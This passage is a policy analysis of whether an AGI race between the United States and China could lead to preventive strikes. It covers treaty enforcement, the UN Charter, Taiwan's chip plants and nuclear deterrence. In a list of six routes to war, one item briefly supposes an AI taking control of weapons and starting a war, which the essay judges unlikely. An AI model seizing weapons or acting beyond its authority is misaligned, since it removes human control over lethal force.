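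The last-resort rule has a large exception for emergencies. Scher and colleagues justify early force by arguing that threats from superintelligence could develop very quickly, but a government could use the same argument to call almost any case an emergency. Each member can also decide for itself that the evidence is credible, because the council reviews an attack only afterwards. Inspections need the whole council's agreement. If its reviews did too, the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

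Scher and colleagues cite sanctions on Iran, Stuxnet, the June 2025 strikes on Iran and the 1998 bombing of Iraq as precedents. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, so these cases provide little evidence of how the treaty would work against China or the United States.

### Enforcing a known standard

In the RAND papers by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage accepts that a coalition might have to threaten force in extreme cases, for example if a country let AI do dangerous research with no human oversight. He distinguishes this from a government attacking because it fears a rival's progress. The coalition would be enforcing a well-defined safety standard that the country had broken, whereas the government would be attacking partly because no such standard existed.

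A country that knows the limit can avoid an attack by staying below it, but if its rival would attack out of fear of losing the race, the country can stay safe only by falling behind. Brundage also proposes that the coalition try milder penalties before using force, with a clear trigger for each. The coalition could stop selling the country chips, switch off chips remotely, impose tariffs or cut off trade, and it would reward countries that complied.

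Article XII fits Brundage's description well when the target has signed the treaty, but less well when it has not, because other countries would then be using force to impose a limit that the target never accepted. Stokes's proposal has no common standard. The thresholds he wants Washington to track could become one only if the United States published them and agreed to obey them itself.

### The legal question

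Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state. A state may still use force with the Security Council's authorisation, which either the United States or China could veto. Otherwise it has to rely on Article 51, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

Lawyers disagree about whether a state must wait to be attacked before it uses force in self-defence. Some read Article 51 literally and say it must. Others accept force against an imminent attack, and usually cite the *Caroline*. British forces destroyed this American steamer in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, argued that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". In 2002 the Bush administration claimed a much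 wider right to act against threats, even when the time and place of an attack were uncertain. Most governments rejected that claim. A UN panel concluded in 2004 that a state could act alone against an imminent attack, but needed the Security Council's approval to act against a more distant threat.

In 1981, after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in a preventive attack, all 15 members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted to condemn the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter.

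An American strike to stop China from getting AGI first would be even harder to justify as self-defence than Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor. Israel could argue that Iraq, which considered itself at war with Israel, was building a weapon to use against it. A Chinese company training a general-purpose model is not preparing an armed attack, and fear of losing power does not justify force in self-defence.

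Scher and colleagues rely on Article 51, and they have a somewhat better argument. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed that governments judge whether an attack is imminent partly by how much harm it would do and whether they would get another chance to prevent it. If superintelligence could kill everyone and nobody could stop it once it existed, both considerations would favour acting early. But Bethlehem was writing about armed attacks, and a company that loses control of its AI has not launched one.

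Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states could treat building superintelligence as an act of war. The American bombing study that Anderson led in the 1940s made a similar claim about enemy weapons programmes. Hendrycks and Khoja's claim would be just as easy to abuse.

International law also excuses some violations that a state commits to avert a grave and imminent peril. This defence of necessity does not cover aggression, so it would probably not cover a missile strike, though it might cover a minor cyber operation.

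The treaty would improve the legal position between its members, because each would have agreed in advance to accept Protective Actions. However, the UN Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it, and a treaty cannot bind countries that have not joined. The safest legal route would be a Security Council resolution authorising enforcement, which the United States, China, Britain, France and Russia would each have to support or abstain on.

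Legal objections may not stop a determined government. In June 2025 the United States told the Security Council that it had bombed Iran in collective self-defence of Israel, although one of its stated aims was to destroy Iran's ability to enrich uranium. The law still affects how many allies would help the attacker and how much support the country attacked would get if it retaliated.

The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that if a use of force would be unlawful, threatening it is unlawful too. A public American threat to bomb Chinese data centres could therefore violate the UN Charter even if the United States never carried it out.

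### Could such proposals provoke an attack?

In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, calls talk of bombing data centres irresponsible and warns that the idea is taking hold in capitals around the world. A Chinese planner who reads Stokes may conclude that the United States will attack if China takes the lead. China could then hide its best work, put its data centres underground or prepare to strike first. Such proposals also make conflict look inevitable, and Burdette and Demelash link that belief to preventive attack.

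Scher and colleagues answer that they made their treaty explicit on purpose. They argue that governments might use force against a superintelligence project regardless of a treaty's terms, and that written rules can clarify what countries should avoid and limit what an attacker may do. Wildeford and Delaney, who doubt that mutual sabotage would work, offer some support for this argument. They think a race to superintelligence could cause confrontations more dangerous than the Cuban missile crisis, partly because the rules of engagement would be much less clear.

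That reply works better for a treaty that both governments have signed than for American plans against China. Stokes's defence is that officials need to understand the technology before a crisis, as earlier officials had to understand nuclear weapons. The debate over the Chinese bomb supports him, since Robert Johnson's study of possible attacks helped persuade Washington not to launch one. But Johnson worked in secret, and the government could study strikes on data centres in the same way, without the Chinese public reading about it.

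The damage so far seems limited. In November, two months after the Chinese commentaries appeared, Trump said he and Xi had agreed on joint guardrails for AI. Chinese leaders may have ignored a think tank's report, and they would probably react differently to the same proposal from the Pentagon.

### Would anyone believe the threat?

A country with nuclear weapons may doubt that anyone would bomb it over a training run. Yudkowsky answers that leaders who understood the danger would fear superintelligence more than nuclear war.

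Suppose a strike on a nuclear-armed country has a 20% chance of starting a war that kills two billion people. The expected loss is 400 million lives. If the AI project has a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth, the expected loss from leaving it alone is 800 million. A strike that removed the whole danger would then be worth the risk. A strike that removed half of it would only break even, and most attacks on AI projects would probably only delay them. If leaders put the chance of extinction at 1%, they should expect a strike to kill far more people than it saves.

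The threat is therefore believable only if the target thinks the attacker truly fears extinction and expects the strike to work. Yudkowsky and Soares, who think extinction is very likely, could justify a strike with only a small chance of preventing it. Few governments share their view. Scher and colleagues themselves wrote in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. A threat to bomb China merely to stop it from winning is harder to believe, because the United States would survive coming second and might not survive a nuclear war.

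Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to be on the same side, joined by most other countries. The coalition would then mainly have to deter weaker countries, which is far easier. But the treaty would also have to hold between Washington and Beijing. If one caught the other cheating, it could leave the treaty and restart its own AI work without using force. Scher and colleagues recognise that leaders might consider this. A threat to withdraw is much more believable than a threat to bomb, although withdrawing would restart the race that the treaty was meant to stop.

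## Taiwan: whether dependence on its chips deters or invites war

China claims Taiwan, a self-governing democracy of about 23 million people, and has never ruled out taking it by force. The United States has deliberately left unclear whether it would defend the island. Taiwan makes most of the chips that frontier AI runs on. A war there could cut off the supply of new chips and so delay American AI far more than strikes on a few data centres would.

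Taiwan makes more than 90% of the world's leading-edge chips, according to the U.S. Commerce Department's *Taiwan Country Commercial Guide*. The industry's dominant company, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), is a foundry, meaning it makes chips to other companies' designs. According to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026), TSMC's share of the world foundry market rose from 64.4% in 2024 to 69.9% in 2025, and its sales were nearly ten times those of Samsung, its closest rival.

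American AI companies have no good substitute for TSMC. The technology analyst Ben Thompson notes in *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (Stratechery, 2025) that TSMC makes Nvidia's chips as well as those that Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. Sherry Hsiao, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in 2026, adds in *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* that OpenAI chose TSMC to make its first in-house chip, and that Nvidia's Vera Rubin system relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan.

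China imports nearly half of Taiwan's chips, according to INS MAG's *Taiwan's £7.5tn secret weapon is disintegrating* (2026). But American export controls have cut Chinese AI companies off from many of the best ones.

### The silicon shield

The journalist Craig Addison popularised the term "silicon shield" in a 2001 book of that name. It refers to the idea that the world's need for Taiwan's chips protects the island from attack. *The Silicon Shield Erosion*, published by the Swedish think tank ISDP, splits this idea into two claims. One is that China will not invade because a war would cut off chips it needs. The other is that the United States is more likely to defend Taiwan because it needs the chips too.

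Even if the United States won a war over Taiwan, it could still lose the supply of chips, because the fighting might destroy the plants. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy, argued in 2022 that a war with China would harm the United States far more than losing the chips would. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, also warns against letting chips draw the United States into a war.

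American officials have treated the country's dependence on Taiwan's chips as a problem to fix. In September 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, pressed Taiwan to move half of its chip production to the United States. *Will America Tinker with Taiwan's "Silicon Shield"?* (Lomberg, 2025) describes this as a demand that Taiwan comply or risk losing American military protection.

The belief that chips protect Taiwan may also have made it easier to attack. Defense Priorities thinks this belief probably contributed to the island's low military spending. *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says* (Fan, 2026) reports that David Feith, a former White House official, told a forum in Taipei in June that Taiwan's role in AI was irreplaceable for the foreseeable future, but that underinvestment in defence would be a concern. Taiwan now hopes that drones as well as chips will deter China,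 according to *How Taiwan Is Turning Tech Supremacy Into a Security Shield* (Campbell, 2026).

### Seizing the plants

China might invade Taiwan partly to capture its chip plants. Defense Priorities quotes a Chinese economist who said in 2022 that if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia, "we must seize TSMC". It also quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who warned in 2021 that the United States could go from two generations ahead in chips to perhaps two behind if China absorbed Taiwan.

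But China would find captured plants very hard to run. Defense Priorities and Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, describe several obstacles:

- A sudden shutdown damages chipmaking equipment, and repairing or replacing it can take months or years.
- The most advanced production lines need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print tiny circuit patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and ASML and TSMC can reportedly disable them remotely.
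- The plants need German optics, Japanese chemicals and mostly American design software, and all of these suppliers could stop deliveries.
- An occupying force would have trouble keeping TSMC's engineers.

Pham and Scholten call this network a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers interlocked their shields. They argue that it protects Taiwan better than TSMC could by itself, because China would have a much better reason to invade if TSMC could make advanced chips using only Taiwanese supplies.

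### Destroying the plants

These obstacles don't protect Taiwan from an attacker that only wants to deny the United States the chips. In Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* (2026), Thompson points out that Chinese missiles could destroy the plants without an invasion. He argues that if only the United States had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be to take TSMC "off of the board".

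*Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) argues that losing Taiwan's chip plants would badly slow American AI today, but will matter less once TSMC's American plants can operate independently and meet more of the demand. If Chinese leaders feared that the United States was about to gain an insurmountable lead, they would have a reason to act against Taiwan before then.

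Export controls add to the danger because they leave China with less to lose from a war over Taiwan. Thompson argues that China used to have a strong incentive to leave Taiwan alone because it needed TSMC's chips. The controls pushed China to manage without those chips, while the AI boom made the United States more dependent on TSMC. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* reported that the moderator of one session of the simulation Intelligence Rising likewise ruled that a total American ban on chip exports to China had raised the odds of an invasion.

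Dale Copeland, whose theory of declining powers covers Germany in 1914, also argues that trade discourages war only while leaders expect the trade to continue. *When Trade Leads to War* (Copeland 2022) applies this theory to China and Taiwan.

Japan in 1941 is an example of a state that attacked after losing access to something it needed. After Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina that July, the United States cut off the oil Japan's economy depended on. In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and set out to capture the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

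China's situation is only loosely comparable to Japan's. Chip controls slow China's AI companies, but they don't threaten to bring the country to a halt. Japan could pump oil from captured wells, whereas China probably couldn't make advanced chips in captured plants. A Chinese attack would make sense only as a way to hold the United States back. One reviewer in an H-Diplo/ISSF forum finds Copeland's general argument sensible but has doubts about both the theory and how he tests it.

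### The "Broken Nest" proposal

In *Broken Nest*, McKinney and Harris (2021) propose that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invades. The title comes from the Chinese proverb "Beneath a broken nest, how can any egg stay whole?"

McKinney and Harris doubt that the United States could stop an invasion. A Chinese analyst with naval connections told them that China aimed to complete one within 14 hours and expected American and Japanese forces to need 24 hours to respond. They therefore want to deter China by ensuring that it would be worse off even if it won, without threatening a war between great powers.

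Under their plan, an automatic mechanism might destroy Taiwan's chip plants once an invasion began, and the United States and its allies would help evacuate the engineers. Taiwan could also prepare to fire missiles at Chinese chip plants, including one in Shanghai. The United States would organise an embargo on chip sales to China, and might signal that Japan, South Korea and Australia could build nuclear weapons. It would also assure China that it did not support Taiwanese independence, to make it easier for Chinese leaders to keep waiting.

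Their precedent is Sweden in the Second World War, which threatened to wreck the iron mines that Germany wanted.

China might not believe a threat by Taiwan to destroy TSMC if invaded. Chips accounted for about a fifth of Taiwan's economy in 2024, so carrying out the threat would ruin Taiwan after it had already failed to prevent an invasion. An automatic mechanism would make the threat more believable, but it could go off by mistake. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* argues that destroying TSMC would help China win, because Taiwan's armed forces need advanced chips for their missiles. It argues for a chip embargo alone.

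The proposal also fails if China wants to slow American AI, because Taiwan would be threatening to destroy plants that China wants gone. Even if China had other aims, it would lose less from their destruction than McKinney and Harris expected, because export controls have since cut China off from many of TSMC's best chips.

McKinney and Harris concede that none of their proposed punishments would be enough alone. They also accept that China might one day invade whatever the consequences.

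### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration loosened some controls on China. Pham and Scholten report that it lifted restrictions on chip design software in July 2025 and began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful but older AI chip, case by case in January 2026. By June it had cleared H200 sales to about ten Chinese companies, including Tencent and ByteDance. But Chinese regulators are considering a ban on Chinese companies using foreign foundries, including TSMC, to make their advanced chips, according to Hsiao.

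Thompson would go further than Trump. He would let Chinese companies buy the best Nvidia chips and place orders with TSMC, so that China depended on Taiwan again, but he would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. Amodei has compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The disagreement is hard to settle because access to these chips gives China more to lose from a war but also speeds up its AI. Pham and Scholten prefer narrow controls with clear conditions for lifting them, because they think broad but inconsistent controls push China to become self-sufficient without giving the United States much extra time.

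China is making more chips, but few of the most advanced ones. SemiMedia reports that the market researcher IDC expects China's foundry capacity to pass Taiwan's by 2028, with much of the investment going into older types of chip. According to *TSMC's $265B Arizona Bet Reshapes Global AI Hardware Race* (Hart, 2026), the most advanced reliable process at SMIC, China's leading foundry, is one to two generations behind TSMC's. Pham and Scholten cite assessments that China will not have its own working extreme ultraviolet lithography machine before 2030.

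TSMC began making advanced chips in Arizona in 2025. Hart reports that it now plans to invest $265 billion there in ten chip plants and two plants for advanced packaging, the step that joins finished chips into a working unit. Thompson notes that in January 2026 the Arizona chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging and testing. An attack on Taiwan would therefore have interrupted the supply of American-made chips too. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think the United States is unlikely to achieve meaningful independence from Taiwan's industry before 2030.

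Politicians disagree about how fast chip production will move from Taiwan to the United States. Trump expects the United States to have half of the world's chipmaking by the end of his term in 2029. According to the Chinese newspaper Global Times, Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said in October that he did not know how Trump had worked this out, and that Taiwan would probably still make 70 to 80% of chips in 2035. TSMC's chief executive says a new plant takes two to three years to build, so Trump's date looks very ambitious. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, expects the United States will need decades to match Taiwan's advantages.

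The table shows how each change probably affects the three governments.

| Change | Beijing | Washington | Taipei |
|---|---|---|---|
| More sales of American AI chips to China | Slightly more to lose from a war, and less fear of falling far behind | A smaller AI lead, but less risk of an attack on TSMC | A slightly stronger shield |
| More chipmaking in China | Less to lose from a war | More reason to restrict chipmaking equipment | A weaker shield |
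| More TSMC plants in the United States | Less to gain from destroying Taiwan's plants later, so more reason to act early | Less need to defend Taiwan once the plants are finished | Less influence over Washington in the long run |

The Diplomat's *Silicon Shield 2.0* (2024) argues that TSMC's investments in plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany extend Taiwan's influence by tying its partners more closely to it. Haver Analytics notes that the most advanced research stays in Taiwan. But a former TSMC engineer, now a Taipei city councillor, told Taiwanese media that the loss of money, staff, technology and customers could weaken the silicon shield within two to five years. Taiwan can probably keep its influence as long as the plants abroad depend on research and packaging at home.

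### What a war would cost

Estimates of the economic cost vary widely, partly because they cover different events. Defense Priorities collected the first four estimates in this table, and the last comes from INS MAG.

| Event | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| A year without Taiwan's foundries | $42 billion in lost sales for the foundries and $490 billion for makers of electronic devices |
| Replacing the foundries permanently | At least three years and $350 billion |
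| A Taiwan conflict in which the US imposes sanctions but does not fight | More than $2.6 trillion for the world economy |
| A year of severe war between the US and China | 5–10% of American GDP and 25–35% of Chinese GDP |
| An invasion of Taiwan | £7.5 trillion (about $10 trillion) for the world economy |

The foundry figures date from 2021 and are now much too low. TSMC alone had sales of $122.5 billion in 2025, almost three times the older estimate for all of Taiwan's foundries. If device makers' potential losses have grown in proportion, a year without Taiwan's foundries would cost them about $1.4 trillion.

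Even that is only about a seventh of the estimated cost of an invasion. Defense Priorities argues that the shield is a weak deterrent because Chinese leaders who were willing to fight the United States over Taiwan would hardly be stopped by concern about chips. If the chips did deter them, they could wait until China made enough of its own.

### China's political reasons

China wanted Taiwan long before anyone made AI chips there. The Communist Party treats unification as part of China's national revival, and Xi has tied his own legacy to it. Hsiao argues that the AI race has therefore raised Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing. If Xi mainly wanted Taiwan's chip plants, she adds, China would have little reason to prepare its AI industry to do without them.

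Political events could also lead to war, no matter how much it would cost. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent War?* says China would almost certainly attack if Taiwan formally declared independence. When Trump visited Beijing in May, Xi warned him that mishandling Taiwan could lead to conflict.

Chips are more likely to influence when and how China acts than whether it wants Taiwan. They may matter more now that some of the other restraints on China have weakened. *Understanding the Deterrence Gap in the Taiwan Strait* (McKinney and Harris, 2024) argues that China once had more than enough reasons not to invade, including its inability to conquer the island quickly.

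### Whether an AGI race would change the timing

China has had good reasons to wait before attacking Taiwan. Its military position around the island has been improving, its economy is fragile, and corruption scandals have raised doubts about its armed forces. Thompson argues that the prospect of American AI with real military value could reverse this reasoning, because China would expect its position to get worse.

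Stopping chip deliveries for a year could delay American AI by about a year, which is longer than its current lead of four to nine months over Chinese AI. But a war would delay Chinese AI too. China would lose its imports of Nvidia chips and probably face severe sanctions, and the United States might attack its data centres.

American companies would also keep the chips they already had. The United States has about seven times as much mapped compute as China. If American compute stopped growing and China's doubled every year, China would need nearly three years to catch up, but it would struggle to double its compute even once without foreign chips. Destroying TSMC would therefore be a poor way to take the lead, although it might stop the American lead from growing.

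An attack on TSMC would probably come too late to stop an American breakthrough that was only months away, because companies could continue with the chips already in their data centres. An attack would help China most a few years before AGI, but Chinese leaders would then have much weaker evidence that AGI was coming. If the AI Futures Project is right to expect automated AI researchers in 2027, most of that period has passed. If AGI takes longer, China could remain tempted to attack until TSMC's American plants can work without Taiwan.

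Several political dates fall in the same period. Xi has ordered the Chinese army to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, and the Communist Party will hold its next congress late that year. Taiwan and the United States will both elect presidents in 2028. If China attacked in those years, it would be hard to tell how much AI had to do with it.

A Chinese government that mainly wanted to slow American AI would have safer options than invading. It could blockade Taiwan and lift the blockade if the crisis became too dangerous, although the United States might still respond with force. It could also restrict exports of rare earth metals and magnets, as it did in 2025 in response to American technology controls.

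## The case that AGI competition will not lead to preventive war

Several scholars doubt that China or the United States would go to war over AGI. Fearon makes the strongest argument in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", his chapter in the RAND papers by Kreps and colleagues. He expects well-prepared nuclear forces to keep a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing any first attack, even against a rival with AGI. A country that lost the AGI race could still destroy its rival's cities, so it would have little reason to start a war to avoid losing the race.

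### Why a disarming strike would be so hard

To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy or disable almost all of its rival's nuclear weapons at about the same time. It would need to find submarines at sea, launchers on the road, bombers in the air and weapons deep underground. Fearon points out that thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right.

Suppose the attack has 1,000 essential steps and each has a 99.9% chance of working. If failures are independent, the whole attack has only a 37% chance of success. The attacker can add spare missiles and sensors so that one failure doesn't ruin the plan, but it can't rehearse the whole attack against a real enemy. Even a superintelligent planner would therefore struggle to tell whether the true odds were 37% or 99%, and a leader who ordered the attack would risk losing several cities based on an estimate that nobody could check.

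The defender can worsen the attacker's odds by building decoys, moving its weapons and choosing hiding places at random. Andrew Lim, who has written with Fearon, suggests that if AI could find submarines in the ocean, countries could keep them in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or China's Lake Qinghai. An attacker might hack a rival's command system and shut it down, but Fearon expects the effect to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the system recovered.

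Fearon accepts that AGI could make a first strike against today's nuclear forces more likely to succeed. He expects the threatened state to respond with more weapons and better protection for them, which would be expensive and possibly dangerous.

### What more intelligence cannot calculate

Edward Geist of RAND goes further in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). As Fearon summarises it, Geist uses results from theoretical computer science to argue that no computer could solve some of the problems a disarming strike involves. The main one is sensor fusion, or combining reports from many sensors into a single picture of where everything is.

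For example, suppose satellites each spot the same 20 trucks, some of which carry missiles, and a computer has to work out which sightings show the same truck. With two satellites, there are about 2.4 × 10^18 possible matchings, but a standard method finds the best one quickly. With three, there are about 6 × 10^36, and no known method is fast for every three-satellite problem.

This limit may matter less than it seems. Problems that are hopeless in the worst case are often manageable in practice, and an attacker with enough cheap missiles could simply hit every truck. Missing information is a firmer limit, because no amount of computing will locate a submarine that no sensor has detected. Geist's argument is therefore most convincing when the defender keeps investing in concealment and decoys.

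Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly argues that even a perfect mind would sometimes lose ordinary battles, because good commanders avoid being predictable. If an enemy chooses between two roads by tossing a coin, even the best general will guess the right one only half the time. Weisiger cites Germany's conquest of France in 1940, which could have failed disastrously if the French and British had understood the plan sooner. An AGI might find the best gamble available, but it could still lose.

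Weisiger also expects each side to adapt to whatever gives the other an advantage, as both armies in Ukraine have done by using jamming and nets against drones. But a commander needs at least one option that could work. If AGI gave one side enough drones to guard both roads its enemy could take, the enemy would gain nothing by choosing between them at random.

### What a lead could buy

North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade, and the United States has not been able to make it give them up. Fearon concludes that an AGI lead would give a country little ability to conquer or coerce a nuclear state, however much it increased that country's wealth and conventional power.

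He compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear states is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Suppose a state would lose V by giving way and C in a nuclear war. If standing firm works unless war breaks out, the state should stand firm as long as the risk of war is below V/C. Kim Jong Un might consider losing power almost as bad as a nuclear war, which would put his V/C close to 1. If the United States valued removing Kim at only a hundredth of what it would lose in a nuclear war, it would accept a risk of no more than 1%, and Kim would outbid it.

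In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) agree that the winner of the race would not rule the world if deterrence survived. But they expect the winner to do much better in proxy wars and in disputes that matter too little to its rival to justify a nuclear threat. If China won, for example, the United States could still protect its own territory but probably could not use nuclear threats to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

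Even if Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, losing the AGI race could take away much of a country's influence abroad. Under his own theory of preventive war, a state may fight to avoid a worse peace even if it doesn't fear invasion. That motive seems too weak to justify risking nuclear war over most disputes. Taiwan is the obvious exception, because Chinese leaders care about it so much.

### Could AI make retaliation impossible?

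Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* replies in technical detail to arguments like Fearon's. A counterforce strike targets an enemy's weapons instead of its cities. Pimpale imagines a surprise strike in peacetime, when most of a country's missiles, bombers and submarines are in known places. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the warning and order retaliation. The attacker would then have to find only the few submarines at sea and shoot down anything the other side still launched.

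Today's missile defences are far too weak for this. By Pimpale's figures, the United States has only 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. But AI could make weapons much cheaper to design and build. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, a shorter version of Pimpale's argument, suggests the cost of military hardware could fall tenfold by the mid-2030s. Pimpale thinks a superpower could then afford thousands of interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in space.

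Suppose a country has 600 warheads, about as many as China, and a first strike destroys 95% of them. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* points out that even the remaining 5% could do enormous damage. The table shows what would happen if the country launched all 30 surviving warheads at an attacker with missile defences.

| Interceptors fired at each warhead | Chance that each interceptor hits | Warheads expected to get through | Chance that none gets through |
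|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 6 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 55% | 1.2 | 28% |
| 2 | 90% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 4 | 90% | 0.003 | 99.7% |

With four good interceptors per warhead, the attacker would almost certainly escape missile retaliation. If nine convincing decoys accompanied each warhead, the attacker would need 1,200 interceptors, still far fewer than Pimpale envisions.

But the table's figures rest on the assumption that interceptors fail independently. If there were a 5% chance that a shared software flaw disabled them all, the chance of stopping every warhead would be at most 95%. So Fearon's objection about testing still applies to a very large shield.

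Pimpale estimates that a country with a big enough AI lead could be ready to disarm its rival in two to five years. The scenario is set between 2032 and 2038 and assumes AI that can do most programming. Forecasts like those of the AI Futures Project suggest that such AI will arrive sooner, although building and launching the weapons could still take years.

A long build-up is a problem for the attacker because it gives the rival time to catch up. Pimpale puts the current American lead at seven months. If the lead stayed at seven months and the build-up took two years, the rival would have AI as good as the attacker had at the start with 17 months still to go, and could use it to develop countermeasures. The plan therefore needs a lead that is years long or keeps growing. Pimpale thinks the lead could grow once AI speeds up AI research.

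A slow build-up could also provoke the preventive attack that Fearon considers unnecessary. A government that watched its rival launch tens of thousands of interceptors would have much clearer evidence of danger than any AI test could provide. But once the interceptors were in orbit, it would be too late to stop them by bombing data centres. A country that wanted to attack the AI programme would have to do so earlier, on weaker evidence. The leading country might also disguise its weapons as something harmless, such as data centres in space, and its rival might then suspect that real data centres in space were weapons.

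Pimpale thinks a treaty would be the best outcome for both countries, but painful for the weaker one. The leading country would demand terms based on the power it expected to have in a few years, not on the small gap at the time.

The leader could address the commitment problem directly by backing its promises with collateral, such as missile designs or model weights that its rival would receive if the leader broke the treaty. But the two countries would have to agree on who held the collateral and who decided whether the leader had cheated. The designs would also lose value as the leader moved further ahead.

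### Six routes from AI to war

*Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (2025), by Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, considers AI and war in general and concludes that AI probably won't cause a major war. Mueller cites the article in the RAND papers, where he names five states of mind that AI could create or worsen in leaders: insecurity, hubris, perceived invincibility, hatred and confusion. He also mentions that AI could start a war by itself. For any of the five states of mind to lead to war, deterrence would also have to fail, meaning that leaders would have to decide that using force was worth the risks.

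- **Insecurity:** A government attacks because it fears what a rival's AI will be able to do. This is the motive for preventive war, and it faces all the obstacles that Fearon describes.
- **Hubris:** Leaders overestimate their own AI and expect an easy victory. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) compares this with the belief before the First World War that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker, when in fact they favoured the defender.
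- **Perceived invincibility:** A country with AGI believes that nobody can hurt it. A rival with nuclear weapons could still prove it wrong, so countries without them have more to fear from this.
- **Hatred:** AI propaganda makes two countries more hostile to each other. That could make a quarrel more likely, but a nuclear war would be no less destructive.
- **AI acting alone:** An AI takes control of weapons and starts a war. Mueller considers this unlikely and avoidable, at least in the near term. In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons.
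- **Confusion:** AI gives leaders false information or makes a rival harder to understand. This spring the American military reportedly prepared to intercept a Chinese ship after a chatbot misidentified its cargo, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Experts warn of AI warfare risk*.

Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. Even after a false alarm, somebody has to decide to fight. This is somewhat reassuring in the case of the Chinese ship, but confusion and insecurity are more dangerous together, because a government that already fears a rival's AGI is more likely to believe a false report that the rival has achieved it.

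### The record between nuclear powers

No nuclear-armed state has started a preventive war against another. India and Pakistan fought in 1999 and 2025, but over Kashmir and terrorism, not to stop a shift in power.

The closest parallel to the fear of an AGI-enabled first strike comes from the 1980s. Pimpale describes a secret 1983 American study that found that, under generous assumptions, the United States might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. The Americans could also track almost all Soviet missile submarines. Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack enough to have their spies watch for signs of one, but they did not strike first.

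This record is encouraging, but it includes few real tests. Suppose nuclear states have had five serious opportunities for preventive war with each other, and each had a 30% chance of leading to war. There would still have been about a one-in-six chance that all five passed peacefully. Also, no nuclear state has faced a believable prospect of losing its deterrent within months.

### Would leaders trust their deterrent?

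The argument that AGI competition will not lead to preventive war is weakest in assuming that leaders will believe their deterrent is safe. Fearon argues that no attacker could be confident that a disarming strike would work, because nobody could test one. But the threatened country could not test one either. If Chinese leaders heard that an American AI had found a new way to track submarines, they could not be sure that it would fail in a war. John Shanahan, a retired American general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, warns that AI able to locate missile submarines reliably could weaken a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate (Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*).

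Mueller's argument that leaders act on what they believe is therefore the best reply to Fearon. Weisiger accepts much the same point, since he expects preventive war to be unlikely only if policymakers share his view of AGI's limits. According to AI Frontiers, they may not share it. China has deterred the United States with about 16% as many nuclear warheads, but leaders seem to believe that falling behind in AI means losing everything.

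A frightened government would have alternatives to war. It could send more submarines to sea and disperse its mobile launchers within days or weeks, then add decoys and missiles over the following months and years. These steps would be far less dangerous than attacking a nuclear power. A fast takeoff would weaken this argument by leaving time only for the quickest measures.

Some of those measures are themselves dangerous. Goldstein and Salib warn that governments might let more officers order a nuclear launch, so that killing the president would not prevent retaliation. Governments might also build "dead hand" systems, which launch missiles automatically unless someone keeps sending a signal to stop them. Such systems could preserve deterrence and so remove a reason for preventive war, but they would make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

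Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see good reasons to doubt that preventive war will happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not work, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear-armed country over research that looks harmless. But they think a government might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. They think this is especially likely if the rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion.

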